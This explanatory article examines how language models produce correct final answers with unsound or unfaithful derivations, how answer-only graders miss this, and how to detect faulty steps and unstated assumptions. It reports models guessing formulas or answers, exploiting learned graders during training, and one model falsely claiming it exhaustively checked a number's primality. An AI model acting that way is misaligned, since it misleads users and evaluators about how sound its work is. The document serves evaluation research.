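# Correct final answers without sound reasoning: how to detect when language models get numerical results right for the wrong stated reasons

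## What a correct final answer does and does not show

People now give large language models quantitative problems from physics, chemistry, engineering and medicine. The response usually contains a final answer, which is a number or expression, and a derivation, which is the written steps that should lead from the problem to that answer. The final answer can be correct even when the derivation contains a false formula, skips the decisive step, or has nothing to do with how the model found the answer.

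A derivation is sound when its premises are true and every step it needs follows from those premises or from earlier steps. An unsupported correct answer is a correct final answer whose written derivation does not establish it. Some papers call this a "false positive" because it passes a test that it arguably should fail. Most tests of scientific ability cannot detect such answers because they check only the final number.

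### Grading by the number alone

For example, a stone falls from rest 20 m above the ground, where the acceleration of gravity is g = 10 m/s². The formula for distance under constant acceleration, h = ½gt², gives a fall time of t = √(2h/g) = √4 = 2 s.

In answer-only grading, an evaluator with thousands of responses to grade stores a reference answer, such as "2 s", and has a program compare each response's final answer with it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the score of a response s as 1 when its final answer â(s) matches the reference answer a*, written â(s) ≡ a*, and 0 otherwise, so nothing else in s affects the score.

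Checking whether an answer matches the reference takes several steps. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) for medical physics, describes a typical grader in full. The program looks for the last boxed expression in the response and, failing that, for an answer line, then the last equation, then the last number. It converts the value to the unit of the reference answer and accepts an answer x against a reference r when |x − r| ≤ b·|r|, where b is a tolerance between 0.5% and 2%. To derive the tolerance from the problems themselves, Nusrat shifted the decimal inputs at random by up to 0.05%, recorded how far the answer moved, added the rounding of the final figure, and chose the smallest standard tolerance that covered the sum.

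Other evaluators choose very different tolerances. Ren and colleagues allow 5%, while *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) uses 10⁻⁶ on two sets of numerical problems. In the stone example, someone who uses 9.81 m/s² for g gets 2.019 s, which is 0.96% too high. That answer passes at 5% and 1% but fails at 0.5%.

Then there is the question of form. The matching rules of *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) count 5 and 5.0 as the same answer, and 1 m and 100 cm, but reject metres where the reference has seconds. Programs handle such cases well enough. They do worse when an answer is a formula or a phrase. The strict matcher in *PhysMent* (2026) failed 35 responses with the correct formula over trivial rounding, and 15 more for naming the right object in a different notation. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a rule-based matcher agreed with the true labels on only 5.95% of a set of hard-to-compare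 answers, against 94.05% for a language model in the same role. (The two figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the set held only cases on which the two graders disagreed, so neither is an error rate for ordinary problems.)

For this reason many evaluators use a judge, a language model that grades another model's response. A judge could in principle grade the derivation too, but the usual instructions forbid it. The prompt for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, includes the instruction "You must NOT grade the reasoning or steps, only the final result." The judge in *StudyBench* (2026) receives the student's whole solution but is told to pass a matching answer "even if the reasoning was imperfect" and to fail a correct derivation that ends in a wrong value.

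### Why evaluators rely on it

Answer-only grading gives the same answer the same score every time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on training language models, adds that the grading program returns its score instantly and costs almost nothing to run, and that the developer knows exactly what the score rewards. Mathematics, code and fact retrieval can be checked this way, but open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot. The book recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible.

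The same properties make the method attractive for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises as

L(θ) = −E[verify(y, y*)] + β·D_KL(π_θ ∥ π_ref).

Here y is the response, y* the reference answer, and verify the checking program. The second term, weighted by β, penalises the model for drifting from a fixed earlier version of itself. If verify reads only the final answer, training does not directly favour sound derivations. According to the guide, a model may find solutions that pass the check without being genuinely correct.

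Developers accept that weakness because learned graders have weaknesses too. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward based on the response's format and a rule-based check of the boxed answer. The developers used no learned grader of outcomes or steps for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

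Comparing a final answer with a reference answer is mechanical, but people write the problem and the reference answer, and both can be wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists traced 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks to their source. The problem or the reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, the grader in 95, and the model's physics in only 19. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6·P/18, which is the same number. After the physicists dropped one of the 50 problems in a condensed matter theory benchmark and repaired 29, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grader. So answer-only grading can understate what a model can do as well as overstate it. Credit for a correct number reached by unsound reasoning is harder to notice,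 because people have little reason to reread a response that passed.

### Five responses to the falling stone

Suppose five responses to the stone problem all end in 2.

- Response A starts from h = ½gt², derives t = √(2h/g) = 2 s, and says that it neglects air resistance.
- Response B writes t = h/g = 2.
- Response C writes h = gt², and then t = √(2h/g) = 2 s. The second formula does not follow from the first, and the two slips cancel.
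- Response D uses the right formula, t = √(2h/g) = 2, but gives no unit and no assumption.
- Response E matches response A word for word. The model, however, had settled on 2 before it wrote the first line, and the derivation played no part in finding the number.

A program that compares bare numbers gives all five full marks.

### Four combinations

If the final answer is either right or wrong, and the derivation either sound or faulty, a response can fall into four classes. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, treat the two as separate yes-or-no judgements, and their results show how the classes can fill up. They took 146 competition problems with definite answers, collected solutions from two models of that time (DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B), and had mathematics graduate students examine the reasoning in three rounds of review. Their percentages convert to these counts:

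| | Sound derivation | Faulty derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 58 | 59 |
| Wrong final answer | 0 | 29 |

Answer-only grading merges the two cells in the top row. It reports 117 correct out of 146, or 80.1%, without separating the 58 sound derivations from the 59 faulty ones. In this sample, all 29 wrong answers had faulty derivations, but so did about half of the correct ones, so a correct answer was little evidence of a sound derivation. The standard was strict, since a single gap or unjustified step made the whole derivation faulty. A more lenient reader would count some of the 59 as sound.

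The cell for sound reasoning with a wrong answer is empty because a derivation with true premises and valid steps should not end in a wrong answer. The closest case is a response that does the work correctly and then reports something else. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem on which GPT-5.6-Sol found the three required factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts, but each time added their reciprocals instead of the factors themselves. A wrong reference answer can also make a good response appear to belong in this cell.

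Graders can score other properties of a response besides its soundness and final answer. In *SciIF*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) score whether a response explicitly states the assumptions, units or method that the task requires, separately from whether the answer is correct. This produces mixed classes, "correct-but-non-compliant" and "compliant-but-incorrect".

### The first counts, in 2022

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) presents the first comprehensive comparison between training on answers and training on steps. It used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems whose answers are all whole numbers. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers matched the correct ones. Another learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written. Imitation required hundreds of tokens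 (words or pieces of words) of human-written text per problem, while training on answers required between one and four.

The two versions had nearly equal final-answer error rates, 23.5% for answer training and 22.3% for imitation. The researchers then had people check 200 correctly answered problems from each version for faulty steps, which answer-only grading does not do. They found a faulty step in 19.8% of the correct answers after answer training and in 11.4% after imitation. These figures are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% if both raters had to object, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one objection was enough. The answer-trained model had the higher rate under either rule.

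In one example of the responses the raters reviewed, the answer-trained model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. It correctly answered 12, but the reason it gave was that "there are 2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, to predict only whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed with the correct labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. When the researchers used it to choose among many responses from the imitation-trained model, the share of correct answers with a faulty step fell from 11.4% to 4.4%. They suspected that recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer, and warned that school mathematics may be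 a favourable case because a wrong step there seldom leads to the right number. OpenAI's follow-up, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, reported that a reward model trained on steps was much more reliable than one trained on outcomes, but left open whether this holds outside mathematics.

The problem persists in stronger models. In 2026, Ren and colleagues judged that between 8.2% and 44.1% of credited answers, depending on the model, relied on an invalid shortcut.

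### When the difference matters

Sometimes it does not matter whether the reasoning is sound. Uesato and colleagues concede that where people can check an outcome quickly and reliably, the rate of wrong final answers is a fairly complete measure. A chip designer, for example, can measure a layout's power consumption without caring how the layout came about. Similarly, all five responses are equally useful to someone who only wants to know when this stone lands.

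But people usually want to use the result again, for another height or another planet, and then they reuse the formula rather than the 2. Nusrat found a real case like response C in the answers OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave to 20 problems on calibrating a radiotherapy beam. Seven answers passed, and four of them contained the same two errors: a correction formula for the wrong type of beam, which lowers the dose, and an incorrect conversion of beam quality, which raises it. Nusrat then reproduced both errors on ten public problems. The errors cancelled well enough to pass on seven of the ten when the conversion error was smallest and on two when it was largest, so whether the number came out right depended on the patient's machine and on luck.

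A score is also used to infer an ability, which Ren and colleagues point out rests on the unstated assumption that a correct response exercised the ability the problem was meant to test. Nusrat's beam problems show how weak this assumption can be. Their answers vary so little that giving the same number for every problem of that type would pass 29% of the time. Some required corrections are smaller than the tolerance, and when Nusrat deliberately left out either of two such corrections, the grader never detected the omission. Even a model that is competent at producing the number may fail at closely related tasks. GPT-6 Luna applied one distance correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, but then approved 16 of 20 worksheets in which a fictitious colleague had omitted it. Nusrat chose this test after seeing earlier results, so it shows that the gap exists but doesn't measure how common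 it is.

The difference matters most where no reference answer exists, as in research. GPT-5.6-Sol scores close to 90% on five of the six physics benchmarks after correction, but when Ansari and colleagues gave GPT-based agents several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents fully solved none of them. A physicist has to judge a proposed solution to such a problem by its derivation. Mathematicians can leave part of that job to proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a formal proof. A proof checker could confirm that t = √(2h/g) follows from h = ½gt², but not that the air is thin enough, or the stone heavy enough, for h = ½gt² to describe the fall.

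## When a correct answer is justified, and how faulty reasoning can still reach it

Of the five responses to the falling-stone problem, only B and C contain a false step, but D and E also fall short of A. Sorting derivations into sound and faulty is therefore too coarse for some purposes, so it helps to distinguish four properties that a correct answer can have or lack.

### Four properties of a correct answer

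The first property is soundness, as defined above. A derivation rules out rival answers if it shows that nothing else fits the problem. This is strictly part of soundness, because "2 works, so the answer is 2" is a bad inference whenever 3 works too. But it is easy to overlook, because every line can be true even when another answer also fits. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked four leading models of that year how many pairs of positive real numbers (a, b) satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet found a pair by trial, tried some alternatives that failed, and answered that there is only one. That is correct, but the model left infinitely many pairs untested.

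A proof can use the fact that two positive numbers x and y always satisfy x + y ≥ 2√(xy), with equality only when x = y. For the three brackets this gives

(1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) ≥ 2√(2a) · 4√b · 2√(2ab) = 32ab.

The two sides can be equal only if 1 = 2a, 2 = 2b and 2a = b. So a = ½, b = 1 is the only solution.

A response is checkable if it states what a reader needs to check it, such as the formulas, units and assumptions. It is faithful if the written reasoning reflects what led the model to its answer. The five responses compare as follows.

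| Response | Sound | Rules out rivals | Checkable | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full derivation | yes | yes | yes | yes (by supposition) |
| B: t = h/g | no | no | enough to find the error | unknown |
| C: two slips that cancel | no | no | enough to find the error | unknown |
| D: no unit, no assumption | yes | yes | only in part | unknown |
| E: same text as A, not used | yes | yes | yes | no |

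Nobody can fill in the last column from the text alone, because A and E are identical. B and C have some merit in the checkable column. For example, a reader of B can see that h/g is not a time, because metres divided by metres per second squared give seconds squared. A reader could not see this mistake in a response that gave only the number 2.

A strict reader might want A to rule out the other solution of 20 = 5t², t = −2, by stating that the stone cannot land before its release. Most physicists would accept A without this step, and how much a derivation has to spell out depends on who reads it.

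An answer is justified for a reader if the derivation is sound, excludes the rivals, and gives the reader enough to see that it does both. The derivation doesn't have to be faithful, because someone who works through E has the same grounds for believing "2 s" as someone who works through A. Faithfulness matters for questions about the model, such as whether it would solve the next problem the way it appears to have solved this one.

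### Justified, true and lucky

Philosophers have long puzzled over being right by luck. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out one account of knowledge in three conditions: a person knows something if it is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that these conditions are not enough.

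In one of Gettier's two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself will get the job, however, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His conclusion is true, his evidence was good and his inference is valid. Yet he does not know the conclusion, because the coins in his own pocket make it true and he counted only the coins in Jones's.

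The philosopher John Turri, following Linda Zagzebski, describes a recipe for such cases. It starts with a belief that has enough justification, adds bad luck that would normally make the belief false, and then adds good luck that cancels the bad. Response C follows the same pattern, except that its bad luck is a careless formula rather than a misleading company president.

Smith's argument is unsound because one of its premises is false. But a grader who checked only whether each line follows from the line before would find nothing wrong with it. The grader also has to check the premises, which requires knowledge from outside the text.

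A false premise does harm only to the extent that the conclusion depends on it. The acceleration of gravity near the ground is closer to 9.8 m/s² than to 10, so someone who concludes from g = 10 that the stone lands within three seconds has used a false premise. But any value above about 4.5 leads to the same conclusion, so reaching it is not luck.

### Sommerfeld's formula

It can be hard to tell, even for experts and even after a century, whether a correct result was luck. Hydrogen gives off light at certain sharp frequencies, and some of these spectral lines turn out, on close inspection, to be groups of lines very near each other. In 1916 the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld explained this fine structure. He assumed that the electron travels round the nucleus on an ellipse, allowed only certain ellipses, which he numbered with two integers n_r and n_φ, and let the electron's mass grow with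 its speed as relativity requires. The allowed energies came out as

E = m₀c² · [1 + α²Z² / (n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2),

where m₀ is the electron's mass at rest, c the speed of light, Z the charge of the nucleus and α a constant of about 1/137.

Paul Dirac's quantum theory of 1928 leads to exactly the same formula, with j + ½ in place of n_φ, where j measures the electron's total angular momentum, including its spin. But in that theory the electron has no elliptical orbit, and physicists now attribute the fine structure to spin, a property that nobody had proposed in 1916. *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (Suslov, 2024) reports that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle and Erwin Schrödinger called it a computational accident.

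Most physicists who have tried to explain Sommerfeld's correct result think that his two errors, leaving out the electron's wave nature and leaving out its spin, cancel each other. A calculation reported in *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) fits this explanation well. Correcting only the first error, by using a relativistic wave equation without spin, makes the answer worse, because the total splitting at the second energy level comes out too large by a factor of 8/3.

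Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, disagrees. He argues that if two errors cancel, we should be able to correct one and see what difference it makes. Sommerfeld's rules for choosing orbits lack a term of ½ that a modern approximation includes. Vickers added this term to the older derivation that ignores relativity, and the energies did not change, so its absence could not have cancelled another error. He concludes that Sommerfeld had enough of the right mathematical structure, and that the orbits were an unnecessary addition.

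That test covers only the simpler case without relativity. For the fine structure, Vickers cites a calculation by the physicist Stefan Keppeler in which the missing ½ and the missing spin do cancel, so the correct result seems to have been at least partly luck. The match between formula and spectrum could not show whether luck was involved. Contemporaries took the match as strong evidence for the orbits, although the same theory was already failing on neutral helium and on atoms in magnetic fields.

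### What counts as solution hacking

Sommerfeld at least derived his formula, whereas Ren and colleagues study responses that skip the derivation. They assume that each test problem targets some ability, and that experts accept certain strategies as legitimate ways of using it, which can be quite unlike the reference solution. They call a response a solution hack if its final answer is correct but, at an essential step, it replaces the targeted ability with a shortcut that is not among the accepted strategies and yields no valid derivation to establish the answer independently. They ask three questions to apply this definition.

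- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test? Guessing some incidental intermediate value is not enough.
- Does it bypass the ability under test, or does it use that ability in an unfamiliar way?
- Does the argument independently establish the answer, or does it only show that a candidate is compatible with some of the conditions?

The same technique can be legitimate in one response and a hack in another. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with two chemistry problems in which a model tests candidates to identify a salt. In the legitimate response, the model first uses the data to derive an equation between the two unknown molar masses, M_A = 0.7813·M_M + 12.212. It then tries iron, checks every stated condition, and uses the equation to exclude other candidates. In the hack, the model recalls thallium sulfate and confirms that thallium makes up 81% of its mass. It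 never calculates the figure for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), which would have ruled out both. Thallium formate, at about 82%, is a closer match than either.

### Six consecutive primes

The main example in the paper is a problem that gives a 32-digit number N and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200,162.3, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied candidate sequences until one product equalled N. Ren and colleagues consider this response a hack by all three criteria. In their view, the search replaces the number-theoretic derivation the problem calls for and verifies only that the candidate matches the given product.

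They appear to be mistaken on the third criterion. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, apart from the order of the factors, so if six primes multiply to N, no other primes do. The solution therefore only has to show that the product matches, that the six numbers are prime, and that no prime between them is missing. Testing every odd number in the range establishes the last two. For example, suppose the problem is to find two consecutive primes whose product is 323. The square root of 323 is just under 18, and the primes on either side of it are 17 and 19. Since 17 × 19 = 323, no further derivation is needed.

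Even the choice of range is justified. Six different numbers whose product is N cannot all be larger than the sixth root of N, 200,162.3, or all be smaller, so the run of primes must include numbers on both sides of it.

Ren and colleagues introduce the idea with a similar example, a quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so a model that finds two different numbers that satisfy the equation exactly, even by trial and error, has found them all. If it stops after one number, or if the numbers satisfy the equation only approximately, it has not.

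All of this assumes that the model really carried out its tests. In another response from the same study, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number was 23² × 1867. The automatic judge accepted the claim, while an expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

Whether a response uses the intended method is therefore a separate question from whether it justifies its answer. The search for the six primes can be criticized for not using the intended method, but its answer is justified. (Even that criticism is debatable, since estimating the size of the primes and looking nearby is arguably what a number theorist would do.) Response C uses the expected method, constant acceleration, but fails to justify its answer. Some responses fail in both ways. Asked for the longest possible round trip through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, a model asserted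 that the maximum for n = 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted. Checking three small cases does not prove the formula for 1,038 points, and the problem was meant to test that proof.

The first charge matters to an examiner who wants to measure an ability, but not to someone who needs the six primes. Any estimate of how often models "hack" probably includes both justified and unjustified answers, so a reader who treats every hack as unjustified will overestimate the number of unjustified answers.

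### How faulty reasoning arrives at the right answer

Mang and colleagues read model responses to classify the ways faulty reasoning can reach a correct answer. They trained a small model with four billion parameters only on whether its final answers were correct, then collected four responses to each of 170 mathematics problems, most of them from competitions. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a list of failure types, which four PhD students revised after reading the responses. The final list had six types, with 131 cases in total. A response can belong to several types, so the number of flawed responses may be lower.

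Ren and colleagues read responses from much stronger models and named five strategies: numerical search, enumeration, pattern guessing, formula guessing and answer guessing. The two lists overlap, and the routes below are drawn from both.

**Neglected preconditions** were the most common type (34 cases). A response divides an equation by x without checking that x is not zero, or replaces log(x²) with 2 log x, which is valid only for positive x. The final answer is still correct if the true solution is, say, x = 2. This type is often the mildest, because one added line can repair the derivation. It occurs in stronger models too. On the problem with the product 32ab, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the correct answer but ignored the possibility that a denominator was zero.

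**Unverified assumptions** account for 18 cases. For example, a problem might ask for the largest area a triangle can have under some condition, and a response might assume without proof that the triangle is equilateral. The answer is still correct because the largest triangle is equilateral. In another problem, two rectangles have corners D, E, C and F on one line, and all four leading models overlooked that these points can come in different orders. Ren and colleagues describe a more drastic version, in which the model drops a condition stated in the problem and solves the easier problem that remains.

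**Generalising from a few cases** (21 cases) is the same as pattern guessing and includes enumerations that stop too early. In one response that Ren and colleagues reviewed, a model had to find a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. From the tenth term, 16, it estimated that each term is about 1.6 times its position. It then settled on the golden ratio, φ ≈ 1.618, so that the nth term is nφ rounded down. But using 1.61 instead of φ gives the same first twelve terms, so the model could not have determined from them which number was right. The formulas first differ at the thirteenth term, where φ gives 21 and 1.61 gives 20.

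**Errors that do not affect the answer** (15 cases). For example, a response finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the problem asks for |x|. This category also includes errors that cancel. *Two Wrongs Make One Right* (Pizzochero, 2025) works through a well-documented example from the history of physics in detail. A metal's thermal conductivity divided by the product of its electrical conductivity and temperature is nearly the same for all metals, about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ WΩ/K². In 1900 Paul Drude derived such a constant by treating the electrons in a metal as a gas of ordinary particles. His theory gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, which was a great success at the time.

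The result depends on the electrons' squared speed multiplied by their heat capacity. Drude's theory makes the squared speed about 100 times too small and the heat capacity about 100 times too large. If Drude had corrected only one of these errors, his prediction would have been wrong by a factor of about 100. He also made an arithmetic error of a factor of two, which brought his published value to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, even closer to the measurements. Similarly, if a model makes two errors that cancel and learns to avoid only one of them, answer-only grading will mark it wrong where it previously marked it right.

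**Numerical coincidence** accounts for 22 cases, in which the method is wrong throughout but the answer is correct. For example, striking out both sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is the right value. Or a problem asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability, and a response that finds 9/20 instead of the correct 7/22 still gets 29. Response B also belongs here, because h/g and √(2h/g) are equal only when h/g is 2, as it happened to be in the stone problem.

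A longer example comes from the responses that Mang and colleagues examined. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model treated each of the three operations as a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. The process takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and a second round takes it back to (x, y). The point therefore returns to its start after any even number of rounds, so undoing two rounds gives the same correct answer as undoing six, but the model's reasoning did not include this fact.

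**Unexplained jumps** (21 cases) are the "Miracle Steps" in the paper's title. One response sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and continues on the next line with the correct x = 73. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often has the answer in memory. Formula guessing and answer guessing are similar, except that the model jumps to a formula or to the final answer and then checks that it fits.

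Ren and colleagues report a case in which a model had to find the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model got stuck on the tension, wrote that it would "recall known fact", named a parabola, and added two lines of justification. The parabola is right, and the derivation is short. If s is the mass between a bit of rope and one end, then zero natural length makes the tension proportional to the stretch, with horizontal and vertical parts k·dx/ds and k·dy/ds. Tension is the only horizontal force on each bit of rope, so d²x/ds² = 0 and x grows evenly with s. Gravity pulls equally on equal masses, so d²y/ds² is constant and y is quadratic in s. Therefore y is also quadratic in x. An ordinary chain, which does not stretch, hangs in a different curve, and someone who had only memorised "parabola" could not explain why.

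Numerical search and enumeration don't really match any of the six types. A model can find the root of an equation by repeatedly halving an interval, or it can check a list of candidates. Even if every step is correct, the answer is justified only if the search covered all the possibilities or if, as with the six primes, a theorem makes further searching unnecessary.

These flaws differ in how much of the response can be kept once they are fixed. If the response neglects a precondition, the reader can add the missing line and keep the rest. If it makes an unexplained jump, the reader has to supply the derivation but may be able to keep the formula. If it reaches the answer by numerical coincidence, the reader can keep only the number.

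### Different subjects, different shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also counted the shortcuts models take in each subject. The table shows each shortcut's share of the responses that a panel of judge models flagged as hacks.

| Subject (flagged responses) | Formula guessing | Answer guessing | Numerical search | Pattern guessing | Enumeration | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (405) | 44.0% | 24.7% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
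| Physics (139) | 65.5% | 11.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 18.7% |
| Chemistry (138) | 18.8% | 60.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 4.3% | 14.5% |

About 66% of the hacks in physics are guesses at a formula, and 60% of those in chemistry are guesses at an answer. The difference probably comes from what the problems ask for. A physics problem often depends on one relation between quantities, and a model that remembers the relation can skip deriving it, as with the rope. Many chemistry problems ask for the identity of a compound, and a model can name one and compare it with the data. One such problem gives only a salt's metal content, 40.0% by mass. Calcium carbonate is 40.0% metal and copper sulfate is 39.8%, so a model that checks its first idea loosely could accept either.

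Searching and extrapolating account for about a quarter of the hacks in mathematics and few in other subjects. These methods need a target that is easy to test, such as an integer, and Ren and colleagues point out that physics and chemistry problems seldom have one. The "other" category is larger in physics and chemistry because it includes responses that drop a condition and solve an easier problem.

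The exact shares may be unreliable. They cover all flagged responses, including some with wrong final answers, although the definition of a hack requires a correct one. The judges were also much better at detecting shortcuts than at classifying them. On 67 responses that both a human expert and an earlier version of the judge had flagged, the two chose the same category only 47.8% of the time. The contrast between physics and chemistry is probably too large for this noise to explain, but a difference of a few percentage points between two of the smaller categories may mean nothing.

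### "If the number is right, the reasoning does not matter"

Many people find this thought compelling, and for some purposes they are right. As it stands, though, it has only one premise. A valid version needs more:

1. The final answer is correct.
2. The user can tell that it is correct without relying on the derivation.
3. The user wants nothing from the response except this answer.
4. A derivation matters only if the user relies on it, whether to accept the answer or for some other purpose.
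5. Therefore, in this case, the derivation does not matter.

If "some other purpose" includes wanting to understand the result, premise 4 is hard to deny, and the argument depends on premises 2 and 3, neither of which is in the slogan.

Premise 2 is true when there is an independent and conclusive check. Anyone who doubts the six primes can multiply them and test each for primality, and this check works however the model found them. Measuring how long a stone takes to fall is another such check, as long as the measurement is accurate enough to distinguish the right answer from the alternatives.

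A check can fall short of this in several ways. The 81% figure for thallium sulfate checks one condition, but it does not rule out other salts until someone computes their figures too. The primality test on 23² × 1867 would have been conclusive, but the model did not perform it. A check may also repeat the mistake it should detect. Suppose a model uses response B's formula for a stone that falls 45 m. It gets t = h/g = 4.5, and substituting this back into h = gt recovers 45 m, even though the stone actually lands after 3 s.

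If no independent check is available, premise 2 is false and the slogan is no longer convincing. The phrase "if the number is right" assumes something the user does not know, and the derivation is the main evidence for it. In the sample from Guo and colleagues, 67% of the responses with a faulty derivation still had the right answer, so a user who accepted such answers would have been wrong about a third of the time.

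Premise 3 is false for graders, who seldom need the answer for its own sake. They already have it, and want to find out what the model can do. The argument sounds natural for benchmarks because graders can always check the model's number against the reference answer.

All the premises hold for someone who wants the six primes, and the search is as good as any proof. But premise 3 fails for someone who wants to know whether the model can factor large numbers, and the method becomes crucial. The search succeeded because the six primes lie close together, around the sixth root of N. It would fail on a 32-digit number that is the product of two primes of very different sizes, because neither prime is near the number's square root.

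## Unstated and wrong assumptions

The search for the six primes relies on their being close together, which the problem guarantees because the primes are given as consecutive. Most derivations in science also need conditions that the problem does not guarantee, and these are assumptions whether or not the response states them.

### Four ways an assumption can fail

A response may rely on an assumption without stating it. Response D gives t = √(2h/g) = 2 but doesn't mention that the formula ignores air resistance. Nothing in D is false, since air hardly slows a stone over 20 m. But a reader who doesn't know where the formula comes from can't tell from D that it would fail for a sheet of paper.

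A false assumption can also leave the answer unchanged. Suppose a response takes the stone's mass to be 1 kg, sets mgh equal to ½mv², finds a landing speed of 20 m/s and divides by g to get 2 s. If the mass is actually 3 kg, the assumption is false, but m cancels, so the answer is right for a stone of any mass. Another response might assume that the stone falls at a steady 10 m/s and divide the 20 m drop by that speed, which also gives 2 s. This works only because the average speed over this fall is 10 m/s.

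Some assumptions hold in one range but not in another. If the stone fell 2,000 m, response D's formula would give 20 s, but the fall would take about 37 s because air resistance keeps a fist-sized stone from falling much faster than about 60 m/s. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar error in *PHYSICS*, a benchmark of university exam problems. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, identified the relativistic formula for the frequency of light from a moving source but dropped the factor 1/√(1 − v²/c²), on the guess that the problem came from a textbook chapter that omits it. This factor changes the frequency by 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light, which is within the benchmark's 1% tolerance, but by 25% at six tenths. Zhao and colleagues trace 19 of 173 wrong answers by this model to assumptions that the problem did not warrant. They examined only wrong answers, so their count does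 not measure how often correct answers rest on such assumptions.

Finally, the problem may contain an impossible premise. Suppose the problem also gives the stone's impact speed as 25 m/s. A stone that starts from rest and falls 20 m at g = 10 m/s² cannot exceed 20 m/s, so no such fall exists. A model could ignore the speed and answer 2 s, or divide 25 by 10 and answer 2.5 s, but neither answer would be correct.

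### Finding the silent ones

Readers can see a false assumption in the response if it is stated. To find unstated assumptions, they can go through the derivation as follows.

1. List what each equation requires in order to hold.
2. Negate each item, by an amount that could realistically occur.
3. Work out whether the answer would change by more than matters.

A response depends on an unstated assumption if changing a condition changes the answer and the problem does not supply that condition. Response D has only one equation, h = ½gt², which relies on these main conditions.

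| Condition | Does the problem supply it? | Negation | Fall time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stone starts from rest | yes | someone throws it down at 5 m/s | 1.56 s |
| Gravity is equally strong all the way down | no | gravity weakens with height, as it really does | 2 s, to within a few millionths of a second |
| Air exerts no force | no | air slows a fist-sized stone | 2.02 s |

The first condition matters, but the problem states it, and the second makes no practical difference. The remaining condition concerns air resistance, which response A mentions and D omits. For a stone, air resistance changes the result by just under 1%, so D's omission is minor, but it would matter for a table-tennis ball, which would take nearly 3 s to fall.

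The procedure can catch a wrong assumption only if it is on the list. Sommerfeld could not have listed "the electron has no spin" before spin was known. The second step also takes some knowledge of the subject, since the reader has to know roughly how much air slows a stone.

Impossible premises require a different check. The reader takes any number in the problem that the derivation did not use and calculates it from the others. In the altered stone problem, the height and g give a landing speed of 20 m/s, but the problem states 25 m/s.

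### Thirty impossible engineering problems

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested whether models make this kind of check without being told to. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One version of each pair is valid, and the other differs in a single datum or premise that makes it physically impossible. The flaws are of five kinds, with six pairs each:

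- a load above the one at which a beam collapses;
- a gauge reading that contradicts how a beam must move;
- a curved strip, meant to work as a snap-through switch, that is too shallow to snap;
- a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it bursts;
- a disk on a shaft that the problem calls tight after a test has loosened it.

The excessive load and the excessive speed are also cases of an assumption used outside the range where it holds. Formulas that assume a beam is standing can return a number even for a load that would make it collapse.

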